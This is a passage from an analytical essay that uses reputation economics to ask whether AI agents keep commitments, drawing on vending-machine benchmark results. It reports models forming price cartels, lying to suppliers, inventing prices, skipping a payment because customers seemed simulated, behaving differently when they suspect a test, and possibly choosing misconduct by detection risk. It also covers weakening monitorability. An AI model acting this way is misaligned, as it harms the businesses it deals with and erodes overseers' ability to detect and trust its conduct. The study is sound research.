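Andon Labs' results suggest that a model's version is more informative about its behavior than its developer is. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5, tested two months later, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. GPT-6 Astra never lied, while GPT-6 Sol, from the same developer, did. Newer versions do not steadily improve, either. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported none of the deception that Andon Labs had seen in earlier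 Claude models, but *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days later, reported deception again. In further simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

One version's reputation may only partly predict how the next version behaves. Opus 5.5 behaved like Opus 5 on refunds but not on cartels.

Copies of one version share the same weights, the numbers set in training that largely determine what a model does. A breach by one copy is therefore evidence about all of them, in a way that one Italian banker's dishonesty was never evidence about another's. Copies also make far more promises than a king could. In the earlier Bayes example, a single breach cut the estimated chance of trustworthiness from 80% to 29%. With the same odds, if ten customers of ten different copies compare their experiences and find that five were cheated, the estimate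 falls to about 0.1%, assuming all the copies have the same character.

This works less well if the copies have different instructions. The one added line in peralice's experiment changed Fable 5.2's conduct a great deal without changing its weights. A supplier cheated by a copy told to maximize profit has learned more about copies with that instruction than about copies told to deal honestly.

Whether a copy keeps a commitment also depends on who bears the loss from a breach. Suppose a copy gains 10 by a breach, and the news lowers the yearly income of each of 1,000 copies by 0.02. The total loss is 20 a year, worth 80 today at a δ of 0.8, but the copy's own share is only 0.08. If it cares only about its own balance, as the vending machine's instructions encourage, it will break the commitment. The developer earns money from all the copies, so it has a much stronger reason to prevent the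 breach, and it can do so through training. If people blamed AI systems in general, most of the loss would fall on other developers, and the copy's developer would have less reason to prevent breaches.

### New names for old cheats

A king could not easily take on a new identity after a default, but an AI agent's owner can shut it down and start another with a new email address and no track record.

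Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, with internet users in mind. If a new name is free and people treat newcomers well, anyone can cheat, change names and carry on. People can protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly until the newcomers have "paid their dues", because a cheat who changes names then faces the same bad treatment again.

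The ruler in the first example stood to gain 10 from a breach and lose 108 if its other counterparts, together worth 27 a year, all left for good. But if it can return next year under a new name and get its usual business, it loses nothing. If everyone gives newcomers only half the usual business in their first year, the ruler loses 13.5 next year, worth 10.8 today, which is just enough to deter it.

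Honest newcomers lose the same 13.5. If one party in ten is new each year, and nobody gains what the newcomers lose, this caution toward newcomers wastes 5% of all business. Friedman and Resnick study a large population where players meet at random, have finite lives, can change names and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no equilibrium there sustains significantly more cooperation than the one in which newcomers accept worse treatment until they have established themselves, so such waste is hard to avoid. Charging a fee for each new name would also deter cheats, but would keep out honest parties who could not afford it.

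AI systems could make the problem worse or much better. Agents that start and stop in seconds may be newcomers nearly all the time, so a dues-paying rule would apply to most of their dealings. But if a supplier could verify which version it was dealing with, a copy could not escape the version's record by changing its email address. Getting a clean name would then require training a new model. The July games removed this protection by giving the models human names. In ordinary business, a supplier that receives an email usually cannot tell which model wrote it.

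Verified version names would not help for long by themselves, because developers replace their models so often. A version due for retirement next month has little future business to lose by breaking a commitment, like any party near the known end of a relationship. Restraint would then have to come from the developer's reputation, which lasts longer but is a weaker guide to how the next version will behave.

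### Whether anyone would notice

The supplier that matched a soda price Opus 5.5 had invented had no way of knowing it had been deceived. Andon Labs knew because it could read the model's reasoning and its dealings with everyone else, whereas most counterparts see only their own emails.

Let d be the probability that others learn of a breach. The condition for keeping faith becomes

g ≤ γ(v + d·s·V)

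In the first example, s had to exceed about 9% when everyone was certain to find out. If they find out only one time in four, s must exceed 37%. When d is below 9%, the ruler cheats even if discovery would drive everyone away.

An AI agent's own overseers are often best placed to discover a breach, but this is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

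A counterpart can also notice a breach and misunderstand it. Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices all the time, so a supplier that catches a false figure may have found only a mistake. If honest agents misstate a price 30% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, a supplier that thought an agent was 80% likely to be honest should still think it 71% likely after catching a false figure. Ambiguous treaties similarly made it hard to tell whether a government had broken its word deliberately.

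Some models may already choose which misconduct to commit based on the risk of detection. Fable 5 lied to suppliers and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs warns against reading too much into one test, but suggests that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act rather than how much harm it would do. If so, the model behaves like the calculating type of ruler, and verifiable records would restrain it. But its training may simply have discouraged fraud more strongly.

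### When the counterparts are imaginary

Models increasingly suspect that the people they deal with are not real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable 5.2 recognized the vending-machine test and recalled details from a paper about it. The model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in a real business. It may behave well because it expects a grade, as Fable 5.2 seemed to in peralice's task. It may also behave badly because it thinks nobody is really hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment since the customers were part of a simulation. Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation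 awareness*, points out that awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the related model Mythos 5.2. Cheema adds that the company gives little indication of whether this made the model's behavior better or worse.

A more basic problem with applying these results to a ruler is that developers train present models to be honest. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model days before its vending-machine results became news. A model that keeps a promise to a useless supplier may be doing what it was trained to do, without considering its reputation, and one that breaks a promise may be obeying an instruction to make as much money as possible. The model also does not depend on its counterparts for its survival. If the vending business goes bankrupt, the run ends, but the model loses none of what a king would lose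 if his last lender abandoned him.

A better experiment would change one thing at a time. Some suppliers would announce that they were about to retire, so the agent would have no further use for them. In half the runs, all the other suppliers could read how the agent had treated the retiring ones. If agents cheated the retiring suppliers less when the record was public, the difference would measure the effect of a possible spillover. Giving some agents permanent names and others disposable ones would also test Friedman and Resnick's argument.

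Testing AI models with real customers would remove the suspicion that the customers are imaginary. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The businesses shown include one that prints funeral programs, which has made two sales and lost $503, and several that have sold nothing. The models have therefore had hardly any customers they could mistreat.
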